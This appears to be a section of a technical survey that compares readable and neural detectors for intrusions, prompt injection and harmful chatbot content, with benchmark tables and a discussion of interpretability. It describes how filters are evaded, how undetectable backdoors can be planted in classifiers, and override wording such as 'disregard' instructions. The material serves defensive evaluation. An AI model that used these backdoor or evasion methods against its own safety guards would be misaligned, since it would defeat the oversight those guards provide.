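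The averages don't show how widely results varied between training runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs and about a quarter in the other three, although only the random choices in sampling and training had changed. An auditor who tested just one trained copy could badly misjudge the method.

AUROC, a popular summary measure, would also have been misleading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless flow. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them. Most of the scans scored higher than typical harmless flows but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of harmless flows, which set the threshold.

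For the same reason, detectors that learned only from normal traffic did even worse. The two that Zaro tried caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. Harmless traffic contains so many oddities that an attack has to be very strange to stand out. On these data, detectors that learned from other kinds of attack were better at catching a new kind than those that learned only what is normal, which fits what Sommer and Paxson said about the strengths of machine learning.

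The tree detectors also held up better when Zaro allowed larger changes to known attacks, typically by a factor of five. Their detection rates stayed above 99%, while the transformer's fell to 67% and the convolutional network's to 19%. Zaro suspects that the trees rely on features the sender cannot change, such as the server's replies, but has not checked this. He altered summaries of flows instead of real packets, and most of the altered summaries were inconsistent, for example because the stated rate no longer matched the size and duration. Recalculating the dependent features changed the results little, but it doesn't guarantee that real traffic could produce every altered flow.

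XGBoost used 300 trees of up to eight levels, which can have as many as 76,800 endpoints in total. A person can follow one flow through all 300 trees, but nobody can read the whole detector and predict what it will do, so its result should not count as a win for readable models. Operators can try to extract a smaller tree from such a detector with a tool like Trustee, which a later section covers. Zaro did not test a linear classifier, a single small tree or a language model, so the experiment does not show how much detection an operator would lose by using a model that a person can read in full.

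### What the features record

Warrender and colleagues' point about the choice of data matters even more when the opponent adapts. An intruder who knows a sequence model can imitate normal behaviour. The experiment's models used the sequence of system calls a program made, but not the arguments, such as which file it opened. An auditor could check every entry in stide's list and find no mistake, but the monitor would still not check which files the program opened.

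Tandon and Chan, in *On the Learning of System Call Attributes for Host-based Anomaly Detection*, added system call arguments to their model because these may expose attacks that the order of calls does not. Gupta, Nath and Ramamohanarao, in *User Session Modeling for Effective Application Intrusion Detection*, treated a user's whole session as a sequence of events and combined the application's log with the record of which data it accessed. Both changes give the monitor evidence that a better model of the old data could not provide.

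A readable model of normal behavior can detect an intrusion only if the intrusion changes a feature the model records. An auditor should therefore read the list of features before the transition table and ask what an intruder could do without changing any of them.

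## Evidence from guardrail benchmarks

Several researchers who study chatbot guardrails have run linear classifiers and neural networks on the same prompts, although Zaro did not test a linear classifier. Most of these comparisons concern prompt injection, and fewer concern harmful requests. An injection often contains recognisable phrases because it has to give the chatbot an instruction, while a harmful request can be worded like any other request.

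### Three models with the same training data

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on the same 27,093 prompts, about half of them injections. One is a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, weighted by TF-IDF, which plays down terms found in many prompts. The other two are fine-tuned encoders, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. The researchers trained each model five times with different random choices and averaged the results.

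They also ran four unmodified neural detectors. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI specialise in prompt injection, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 were designed for broader use.

Besides an ordinary test of 3,918 prompts, there are five stress sets. The most revealing contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks because they discuss security, chatbot instructions or similar topics. Another has 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming. The remaining three contain disguised attacks, reformatted prompts and a balanced mix of six kinds of injection. These are the main results at a threshold of 0.5:

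| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Hard harmless prompts blocked | F1, specialist fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count logistic regression | 0.966 | 40.9% | 0.951 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 0.889 |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38.3% | 0.960 |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 0.910 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 0.795 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 0.190 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 18.0% | 0.792 |

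On the ordinary test, the linear model is about two points of F1 behind DeBERTa, but it blocks 5.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for DeBERTa. Shire and Kim calculate that in traffic with one injection per thousand prompts, 7.0% of DeBERTa's alarms would be for real injections. The same calculation gives about 2% for the linear model.

The neural advantage nearly disappears on the hard harmless prompts overall, and it reverses on the prompts that the researchers wrote for the test. DeBERTa blocked 48.1% of those 600 prompts, compared with 33.2% for the linear model. On the 872 prompts from public collections, DeBERTa blocked 31.4% and the linear model 46.2%. Shire and Kim chose all these prompts for their difficult subject matter, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

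Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Shire and Kim found no threshold, for any of the three models in any training run, that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and blocked no more than 10% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest average block rates at that F1 were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the linear model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In the run they examined most closely, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of all the hard harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would have unblocked very few of them.

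More training data helped only with familiar material. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security to the encoders' training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but barely changed on those from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested the repair only on the first group would have thought the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try the same repair on the linear model.

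In the specialist fields, DistilBERT's recall on attacks about programming fell to 43.5%, while the linear model's was 91.6%. Both blocked about a quarter of the harmless legal prompts. These results show that a neural network can handle unfamiliar vocabulary worse than a model based on word counts, but they don't show that readable models are better in general, because DeBERTa, another neural network, had the best overall score.

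All three models caught more than 96% of the disguised attacks. But the training data included the same kinds of disguise, so this is weak evidence of how well the models would catch new kinds.

### What the linear model's weights revealed

Shire and Kim could check the linear model's word weights to see why it blocked so many harmless prompts. Among the security-related words, "tool" had a weight of 5.88, "internal" 5.83, "disregard" 5.18 and "system" 5.11. They also searched for this vocabulary in the hard harmless prompts from public collections. Terms such as "disregard" and "instructions" appeared in 22.7% of these prompts, and references to systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2%.

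One user asked for help writing instructions that would make a legal research chatbot resist hijacking. The model assigned this request a 0.85 probability of being an injection because it had learned the vocabulary of attacks, which people also use when writing defenses.

A set of hand-written patterns had the same weakness. In the ordinary test, it caught only 3.5% of the injections and raised no false alarms, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts.

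Knowing why the filter blocks security questions does not make the problem easy to fix. If an operator lowers the weight of "disregard", the filter will block fewer of these questions but may also miss real attacks.

The words "and", "the" and "you" had the highest weights. Shire and Kim set these aside as generic, but an auditor should investigate them. "The" has no obvious connection with prompt injection, so its weight may reflect differences in length or style between the collections that supplied the attacks and the harmless prompts. Removing such words and retraining would show how much the model depends on them.

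The weights explain only the linear model's errors. DistilBERT and DeBERTa make similar mistakes. Shire and Kim suspect that the two models rely on similar associations, but did not test this.

### A linear model ahead of a neural guard

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, reports a much larger gap, this time in favour of the linear model. His detector counts sequences of three to five characters instead of words, and uses at most 15,000 of them. He trained it on 5,000 examples and compared it with the smallest version of Prompt Guard 2, which has 22 million parameters. The test contained 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts:

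| | Linear model | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 92.1% | 59.1% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 31 of 276 | 14 of 276 |
| Median time per prompt | 0.13 ms | 49 ms |

Corll attributes the result to how he organised the training data. He sorted examples by eight kinds of attack and four languages, and filled 31 of the 32 resulting groups. Within each group, he matched attacks with harmless prompts of similar format, topic and length so that the model could not separate them by those features. In an earlier version of the project, F1 fell from 0.837 to 0.788 as he gradually replaced the matched data with unmatched data while keeping the same type of model.

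The effect was also visible in the features. Models trained on less organised data relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password", which indicate a sensitive subject. Models trained on the matched data relied more on signs of an attempt to override instructions.

This is good evidence that careful data can make a linear filter useful, but weak evidence that linear models are better than neural ones, because Corll did not train Prompt Guard 2 on his data. He built both the test and the linear model's training set, and they cover the same languages and kinds of attack. This gave the linear model an advantage, even though he made sure that no test case appeared in the training data.

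Shire and Kim's results suggest that this advantage was large. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of the injections in their ordinary test, while the two encoders they trained for the task had F1 scores above 0.98. To separate the effect of the model from that of the data, someone would have to fine-tune a small encoder on Corll's 5,000 examples.

Corll also tested the models on a separate set of harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks. The linear model blocked 51.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 blocked 21.3%. Raising the linear model's threshold cut the share it blocked to 12.3%, presumably with some loss of recall. Corll proposes the linear model only as a first check, with later stages to handle text that needs more interpretation. He did the study alone, and nobody has yet shown that its results hold on live traffic.

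### When the best detector changes

Akinrele and Gowda trained all their models on the same 694 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests, injections and harmless text. They then tested the models on prompts from the same sources and on three collections from elsewhere. They repeated the training with three different samples and averaged the results. The first two columns of figures give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. The last two give recall when the threshold lets the detector block 1% of harmless prompts:

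| Test | Macro-F1, word counts | Macro-F1, DeBERTa | Recall, word counts | Recall, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.60 | 0.93 | 27.6% | 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 11.1% | 33.7% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.81 | 0.73 | 23.2% | 35.2% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.67 | 0.64 | 3.8% | 9.8% |

Classifying by word counts gives a higher macro-F1 than DeBERTa on both injection tests but a lower one on the other two tests. The best score on the standard injection benchmark, 0.73, came from a logistic regression on vectors from a neural encoder, combined with hand-written rules.

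When the detectors may block only 1% of harmless prompts, DeBERTa has the higher recall in all four tests. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably care more about recall at this limit than about macro-F1. DeBERTa's lead on the lookalike test is uncertain because its recall there varied widely between the three training samples. Neither detector would be much use alone on the standard benchmark, where even DeBERTa missed about nine in ten injections at this limit.

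The word-count model's score of 0.81 may also be partly due to the particular test. The attacks and harmless lookalikes came from separate collections, and Akinrele and Gowda think the attacks contain unusually distinctive wording. The same model scored only 0.60 on new prompts from its own training sources.

Adding readable features can make a filter worse. When the researchers gave the word-count model extra flags for suspicious phrases, such as references to the chatbot's instructions, its macro-F1 on the lookalike test fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and its recall at the strict setting fell from 23% to 1%. The harmless prompts in this test contain such phrases on purpose, so the flags probably raised their scores too. The flags look sensible to a reader, so finding the problem required a test with suitable harmless examples.

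The ready-made ProtectAI detector shows how much these scores depend on the test. It had an F1 of 0.904 in Shire and Kim's ordinary test and 0.539 in an early version of Corll's test. In Akinrele and Gowda's study, its macro-F1 was 0.72 on the standard injection benchmark and 0.45 on the lookalikes. These measures are not identical, but a buyer could reach very different conclusions about the detector depending on which published score they read.

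### Injections and harmful content

The second test in Akinrele and Gowda's table contains harmful requests instead of injections. The word-count model classified 58% of the prompts correctly, and DeBERTa classified 76% correctly. Half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would have given 50%.

For example, the request "Write a letter that persuades my grandmother to move her savings into this account" contains no suspicious phrase. A filter has to infer the letter's purpose, which is hard to do from a list of word weights.

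Akinrele and Gowda also wrote a transparent scoring system for prompt injections, which has the same limitation. It adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override instructions, 2.8 for signs of evasion, and another 2.0 if both occur. Harmful vocabulary adds only 0.9. A prompt that combined an override with evasion scored 8.4, but a request for help with breaking into a computer system and hiding the evidence scored 0.9. The rules are designed to detect attempts to take over the chatbot, so an operator who used them as a general safety filter would miss many harmful requests.

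Neural classifiers do not necessarily detect harmful content well. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from three small neural networks with about 15 million parameters each. One version reached an F1 of about 0.95 on most of its data sources but only about 0.65 on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful content. Chen's fine-tuned encoder also scored only a few points higher than word counts on a broad Chinese safety test. Models seem to need either much broader training or greater size to detect harmful content well.

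Confusing harmful requests with prompt injections can also spoil the data. Corll reviewed 167 examples he had removed from his collection and found that about a third were harmful requests mislabelled as prompt injections. His two detectors also each caught only about 21% of a set of reworded jailbreaks. He first took this as a limit on what either could detect, but then found that the set consisted of plain harmful requests with no attempt to override anything. Auditors should therefore check whether a benchmark tests detection of harmful requests or prompt injections before comparing scores.

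### Neural guards compared with one another

The largest recent comparisons of harmful-content filters include only neural guards, so they show the performance an inspectable model would have to match but not how far short it would fall.

*TRACE* covers 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with answers from four language models and the reasoning those models wrote before answering. The 18 guards it tested had an average F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on the written reasoning. Prompt scores ranged from 39.9 for the first Llama Guard to 91.2 for the larger PolyGuard. A guard's size was a poor predictor of its score. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 66.5, while the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion, scored 85.5.

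PolyGuard scored an F1 of 91.2 on prompts, but it still missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 9.1% of the harmless ones. Its F1 on answers fell from 84 to 30 when the prompts that produced them were encoded.

The test may also favour some guards. All its harmful prompts come from the S-Eval collection, whose creators also released the guard Octopus. Five of them later worked on YuFeng-XGuard, which had the best scores on answers and reasoning. Three language models chose the correct labels by majority vote, so a guard's score partly measures its agreement with those models.

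Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own guard with 34 others and give detailed results for 15 of them. They tested how the guards handle Russian requests before and after changes to the surface of the text. Five of the results are:

| Guard | Parameters | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless blocked, original | Harmless blocked, altered |
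|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

For all 15 guards, at least one of the two error rates rose when the text changed. HiveTraceGuard-Pro still missed few harmful requests but blocked many more harmless ones, while YuFeng-XGuard did the opposite.

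Llama Guard 4 blocked more than three times as large a share of harmless requests on the altered text as on the original, but this would not have been apparent from F1 alone, which rose from 0.49 to 0.78. The model caught more of the harmful requests, but harmful requests also made up 43% of the altered set, up from about 8% of the original, which tends to raise precision and therefore F1.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of the 35 guards overall, but its own developers made three of the 19 test groups. On the other 16 groups, four guards scored higher. It caught 99.9% of the Russian prompt injections in one test, but at least 27.1% of that test overlapped with its training data.

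The developers deserve credit for measuring the overlap and for keeping one set of conversations aside until the guard was finished. On that set, the guard blocked 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on the two sets of replies they had used during development. The replies in the held-out set continued role-play in which someone had attempted a jailbreak, so they are an unusually hard sample. Even so, an auditor who had relied on the development sets would not have expected such a high rate.

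The ranking of guards also changes between tests of harmful content. In a comparison of five guards, Llama Guard 3 had the highest F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, 79.0, and the lowest on ToxicChat, 29.9. An operator needs more than one benchmark to choose between neural guards, just as they do to choose between a neural guard and a linear one.

All these benchmarks use fixed inputs, so nobody could adjust an attack after seeing the verdict, as people did in Anthropic's bounty programmes for its Constitutional Classifiers. The spam experiments suggest that a linear filter would lose much of its recall against a sender who knew its weights. Neural guards would probably lose recall as well, but these benchmarks don't show which kind of filter would lose more.

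### Attacks that take several steps

HMMs and CRFs are largely missing from this evidence. Few studies directly compare them with neural guards on multi-turn attacks, and most of the inspectable detectors that researchers benchmark are linear. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), for instance, describes linear classifiers that run on a CPU and combine word or character counts with eight readable features, such as unusual length or heavy punctuation.

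Researchers use linear models even when the data are sequences. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares logistic regression with a small recurrent neural network that processes up to 16 of an agent's tool calls in order. One version of the logistic regression uses ten summary features, such as the number of calls, the number of different tools and the average length of what the tools return. Only one of these features, a count of immediate repeats, depends on the order of the calls. If the network did better, it would therefore be unclear whether the improvement came from its neural architecture or just from the information about order.

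The ten features are easy to check. Two of them count calls that might change something, which they identify by words such as "send" or "delete" in the tool's name. When an AI assistant labelled the tools, 95.7% of those the keywords matched did change something, but the keywords found only 44% of all such tools. An auditor would also want to know how much the model relies on the number of calls, since Ozmen and Majumdar's classifiers relied mostly on the number of turns.

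Hu and colleagues' neural detector of multi-turn jailbreaks reached an F1 of 0.939 and a recall of 92.1% on a data set of 14,038 samples, outperforming general language models such as Claude Opus 4.7. Its second transformer looks for patterns across turns, such as escalation or a return to a request that the chatbot had refused. Performance dropped significantly when they replaced this transformer with a plain average of the turn summaries. A later section covers *Conf-Guard* (2026), which adds statistical guarantees to multi-turn detection.

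The drop suggests that relations between turns carry useful information, some of which an HMM or CRF could use. A fair test would read each message with the same component and vary only whether an HMM, a CRF or a small transformer combines the results. Any difference in recall at the same false-positive rate would show how much recall an operator gives up for a readable model of the sequence.

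## What reading a model reveals

An operator who accepts lower recall in exchange for a readable filter expects people to learn something by reading it. Sometimes they do, as when the word weights in Shire and Kim's linear detector showed why it blocked harmless questions about security. But readers can also overlook a visible fault, and a dishonest developer can hide one where no reader could find it.

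### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises the common practice of building a model that nobody can follow and then fitting a simpler one to explain it. For decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, she wants developers to build a readable model from the start. Her argument is based on a claim about accuracy and several objections to such explanations.

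Cynthia Rudin claims that readable models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether police will arrest someone again after release. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

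Rudin also offers a theory of why simple, accurate models might be common. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Even if the theory is right, the simple model may be hard to find, because choosing the best short list of rules can take an enormous amount of computation.

Rudin objects to explanations partly because an explanation model can't match the original everywhere. If it did, it could replace the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not show that both models use the same evidence. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race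 too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend instead on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Explanations can also leave out what matters. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a neural network used as evidence for a husky, and the maps for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Opaque scores also cause practical problems. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know that can't adjust for it. With 130 inputs and a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

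Rudin therefore proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are.

Rudin's accuracy claim transfers least well to safety filters. Rudin's experience comes from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes as named features, but text has no ready-made list of features. In Shire and Kim's ordinary test, DeBERTa blocked far fewer harmless prompts than the linear detector, so the strict rule would still allow DeBERTa. The weaker rule looks more useful here, because a word-count model takes little compute to train, yet the largest comparisons of harmful-content guards don't include one.

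Rudin also doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people from gaming a model. If people can game it, she says, its designers probably measured the wrong thing, since raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already given a counterexample: people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Spam is a stronger counterexample, because a scammer who deletes the word "verify" is no more honest.

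### What "interpretable" means

Lipton's main complaint is that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training well enough to prove, for example, that it leads to a single solution. Lipton separates transparency from post-hoc explanations, which give information about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works.

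These distinctions separate filters that people might otherwise group together:

| Filter | Can a person work through all of it? | Do its parts have meanings? | Does training lead to one solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation monitor with 12 numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people labelled the states |
| Logistic regression on 50,000 word counts | No | Yes | Yes, with a suitable penalty on large weights |
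| Linear probe on a chatbot's activations | No | No | Yes, with the same penalty |
| Fine-tuned neural guard | No | No | No |

Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual parts of a model can also be misleading, since even the sign of a weight can depend on which other features the model includes.

Knowing what a weight means is not enough to judge it. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A reader could find the odd weight in the model, but would need to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma to see why using it was dangerous.

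### Trees extracted from network detectors

Trustee, which Jacobs and colleagues published in 2022, builds the kind of explanation model that Rudin distrusts. It runs a trained network detector on a sample of traffic, records the decisions and fits a decision tree to them. It then finds items on which the two disagree, adds them to the tree's training data and refits the tree. Different samples produce different trees, so Trustee repeats the procedure and keeps the tree that agrees best with the others. Finally, it prunes that tree to the branches that handle most of the traffic.

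The trees exposed several shortcuts. One neural network seemed very good at telling VPN traffic from ordinary traffic, but its tree needed only a few bytes from the packet headers. Those bytes differed because the two sets of recordings stored packets differently. A random forest that detected the Heartbleed attack in CICIDS2017 relied on signs of an unusually long connection, which the people staging the attack had left open. An attacker who closed the connection sooner would look quite different.

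Rudin's objection still applies to these trees. Finding one shortcut in a tree doesn't rule out others in the detector, and the tree may give the wrong reason for a particular alarm. But an auditor looking for faults can tolerate some disagreement between the tree and the detector, because the tree is only needed for choosing what to test. The auditor can then change the suspicious bytes and run the detector itself. A readable detector would probably have learned the same shortcuts from the same recordings, but nobody would have needed a second model to see them.

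### Whether readers catch the errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them use it. The researchers recruited 1,250 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. A separate group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

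After ten practice apartments, each person with a model guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were chosen to produce bad predictions. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were much too high.

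People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. This made them less accurate, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't, although the number that caused the mistake was on their screen. For the apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction. A repeat with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels gave much the same results.

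Two further experiments suggest a reason. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing a model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people received a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they missed the odd combination of rooms.

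The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, not security analysts, and an auditor who spends a week with a model has a different task. The experiments are closer to the work of a moderator who sees the filter's score and top-weighted words while reviewing hundreds of blocked messages a day. Such a moderator might do better to judge each message before seeing the filter's reasons. The operator should test that arrangement too, since the readable display that failed in these experiments had also seemed sensible.

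### Faults that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a deliberate fault that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor, then sell applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. They prove that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, though the exact result depends on how much of the model the bank can see.

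If the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. In a mail filter, a message would pass if its last line were a valid signature of the rest. Testers would have practically no chance of finding such a message. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

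When a company offers a guard only as an online service, users can't detect a check hidden in the model. Someone who can read the model might notice the check's extra components, even if they could never produce a message that triggers it.

For some models, even complete access is not enough. One of them uses *random Fourier features*:

decision = sign of Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input as a list of numbers. The trainer draws each list *g*ᵢ and each shift *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision.

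An inspector with all the weights and the training data can't tell the tampered model from an honest one in a feasible amount of time. Doing so would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers rely on being hard. The trainer can use the agreed data and follow the agreed procedure, tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption.

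These full-access proofs don't cover a guard fine-tuned from a pretrained transformer. The hidden layer in the proofs stays random, whereas fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a network. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoors could survive those changes. The sender of a text message also can't add arbitrary numbers to a filter's input. Still, a clean inspection is weak evidence that a guard from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. The researchers suggest controlling the training instead, for example by having the customer supply the random numbers and the supplier prove that it used them. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training.

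### Whether simple models escape

A linear filter with one weight per named word is safer partly because it is too simple to check a signature. A trainer who wanted a secret password would also have to either give some word a strongly negative weight, which an auditor could find by sorting the weights, or spread the effect over many words. Linearity alone offers no protection, since the cosine model is also a linear classifier on top of random features.

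An auditor could catch both tricks by recomputing the weights and comparing them with those the trainer delivered. The auditor would recount the words for naive Bayes, or retrain a penalised logistic regression to its single best solution. This protection comes from what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, not from being able to read the weights. It fails if the trainer has tampered with the training data.

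Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an extra advantage: the suspicious input itself. They describe a game in which an attacker chooses an honest model and chance then picks a trigger. The attacker alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is:

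max(½, 1 − Θ(*VC* × ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor". *VC* is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that models of a given type can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier, it is the number of features plus one. If a backdoor affects one input in a million, *VC* × ε is about 0.00005 for a linear filter with 50 features and 0.5 for one with half a million. The defender will therefore almost always be right about the small filter but may do little better than guess on the large one.

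The defence trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then has them vote on the suspicious input. The samples will usually contain no examples of a rare backdoor, so the vote tends to match the answer a model without the backdoor would give. If the suspect model's answer differs from the vote, the input is probably a trigger. Models that can learn from few examples are therefore easier to defend.

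Christiano and colleagues show that, with realistic limits on computing time, any type of model that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Decision trees of moderate size are especially easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely, because the check takes only as long as running one tree. Logical circuits of moderate size can imitate neural networks, but under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defence works for all of them.

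Simple models avoid undetectable backdoors in this game only because the trigger is chosen at random. The researchers note that letting the attacker choose it would make inserting an undetectable backdoor too easy. An attacker who planned to sell the trigger as a password would presumably want to choose it.

### Explanations that neural guards provide

If the developer is honest, an auditor's main worry is whether a guard's explanation describes how the guard reached its decision. That depends on whether the explanation helped produce the decision or was produced separately.

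*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a guard that marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. Two separate linear layers take the encoder's vectors as input. One gives the verdict and the other labels each word, so the labels are a second output. To train the word labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini did not accept the false premise, they kept the words that appeared in both answers.

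On one test set, the largest version of LEG reached an F1 of 79.6 for its word labels. SHAP and LIME, two general tools that estimate each word's influence by hiding words and measuring how the output changes, scored 45.9 and 31.7 on a comparable classifier. But these scores measure agreement with the words GPT-4o-mini picked, not with the words the classifier used. A tool that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word would score lower.

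Islam and Surdeanu also tested the connection directly, by masking the words that LEG had marked most confidently and running it again. The table gives the verdict's F1 for the middle-sized version, trained and tested on the same collection in each case:

| Collection | Full prompt | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 52.0 | 40.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.1 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

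The researchers conclude that the explanations are faithful. The AEGIS2.0 results show that the marked words matter to the verdict, but masking "kill" also removes much of the harm from a prompt, so any competent guard should change its answer. A list of alarming words from a different model might pass the same test. A better test would compare these results with those from masking the same number of words picked by another method. On WildGuardMix, the verdict usually stays the same when its three main "reasons" are removed, so it must rest largely on something else.

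*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, a faster version of a guard that writes out the case for a prompt being safe, the case for its being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 internal positions and reaches a verdict about 19 times as fast when it handles one prompt at a time. If someone asks for the reasoning, an additional set of weights writes it out from the stored internal states after the verdict, and this text does not affect the verdict.

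Islam and colleagues tested the internal positions by replacing their contents with those from another prompt. Contents from a prompt with the same correct label raised the guard's average confidence in that label, while contents from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is good evidence that the positions influence the verdict, but it doesn't show that the written text describes what they contain. The component that writes the text also has access to the prompt and could generate a plausible argument from that alone. A more direct test would be to swap the contents and check whether the text changes.

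To compare the text with the slower guard's reasoning, one person read 100 examples and judged that all three parts kept their meaning in 72. The reconstructed comparison matched LR-Guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, a user who asked why LR-Guard had blocked or allowed a prompt would have received reasoning that did not support the decision.

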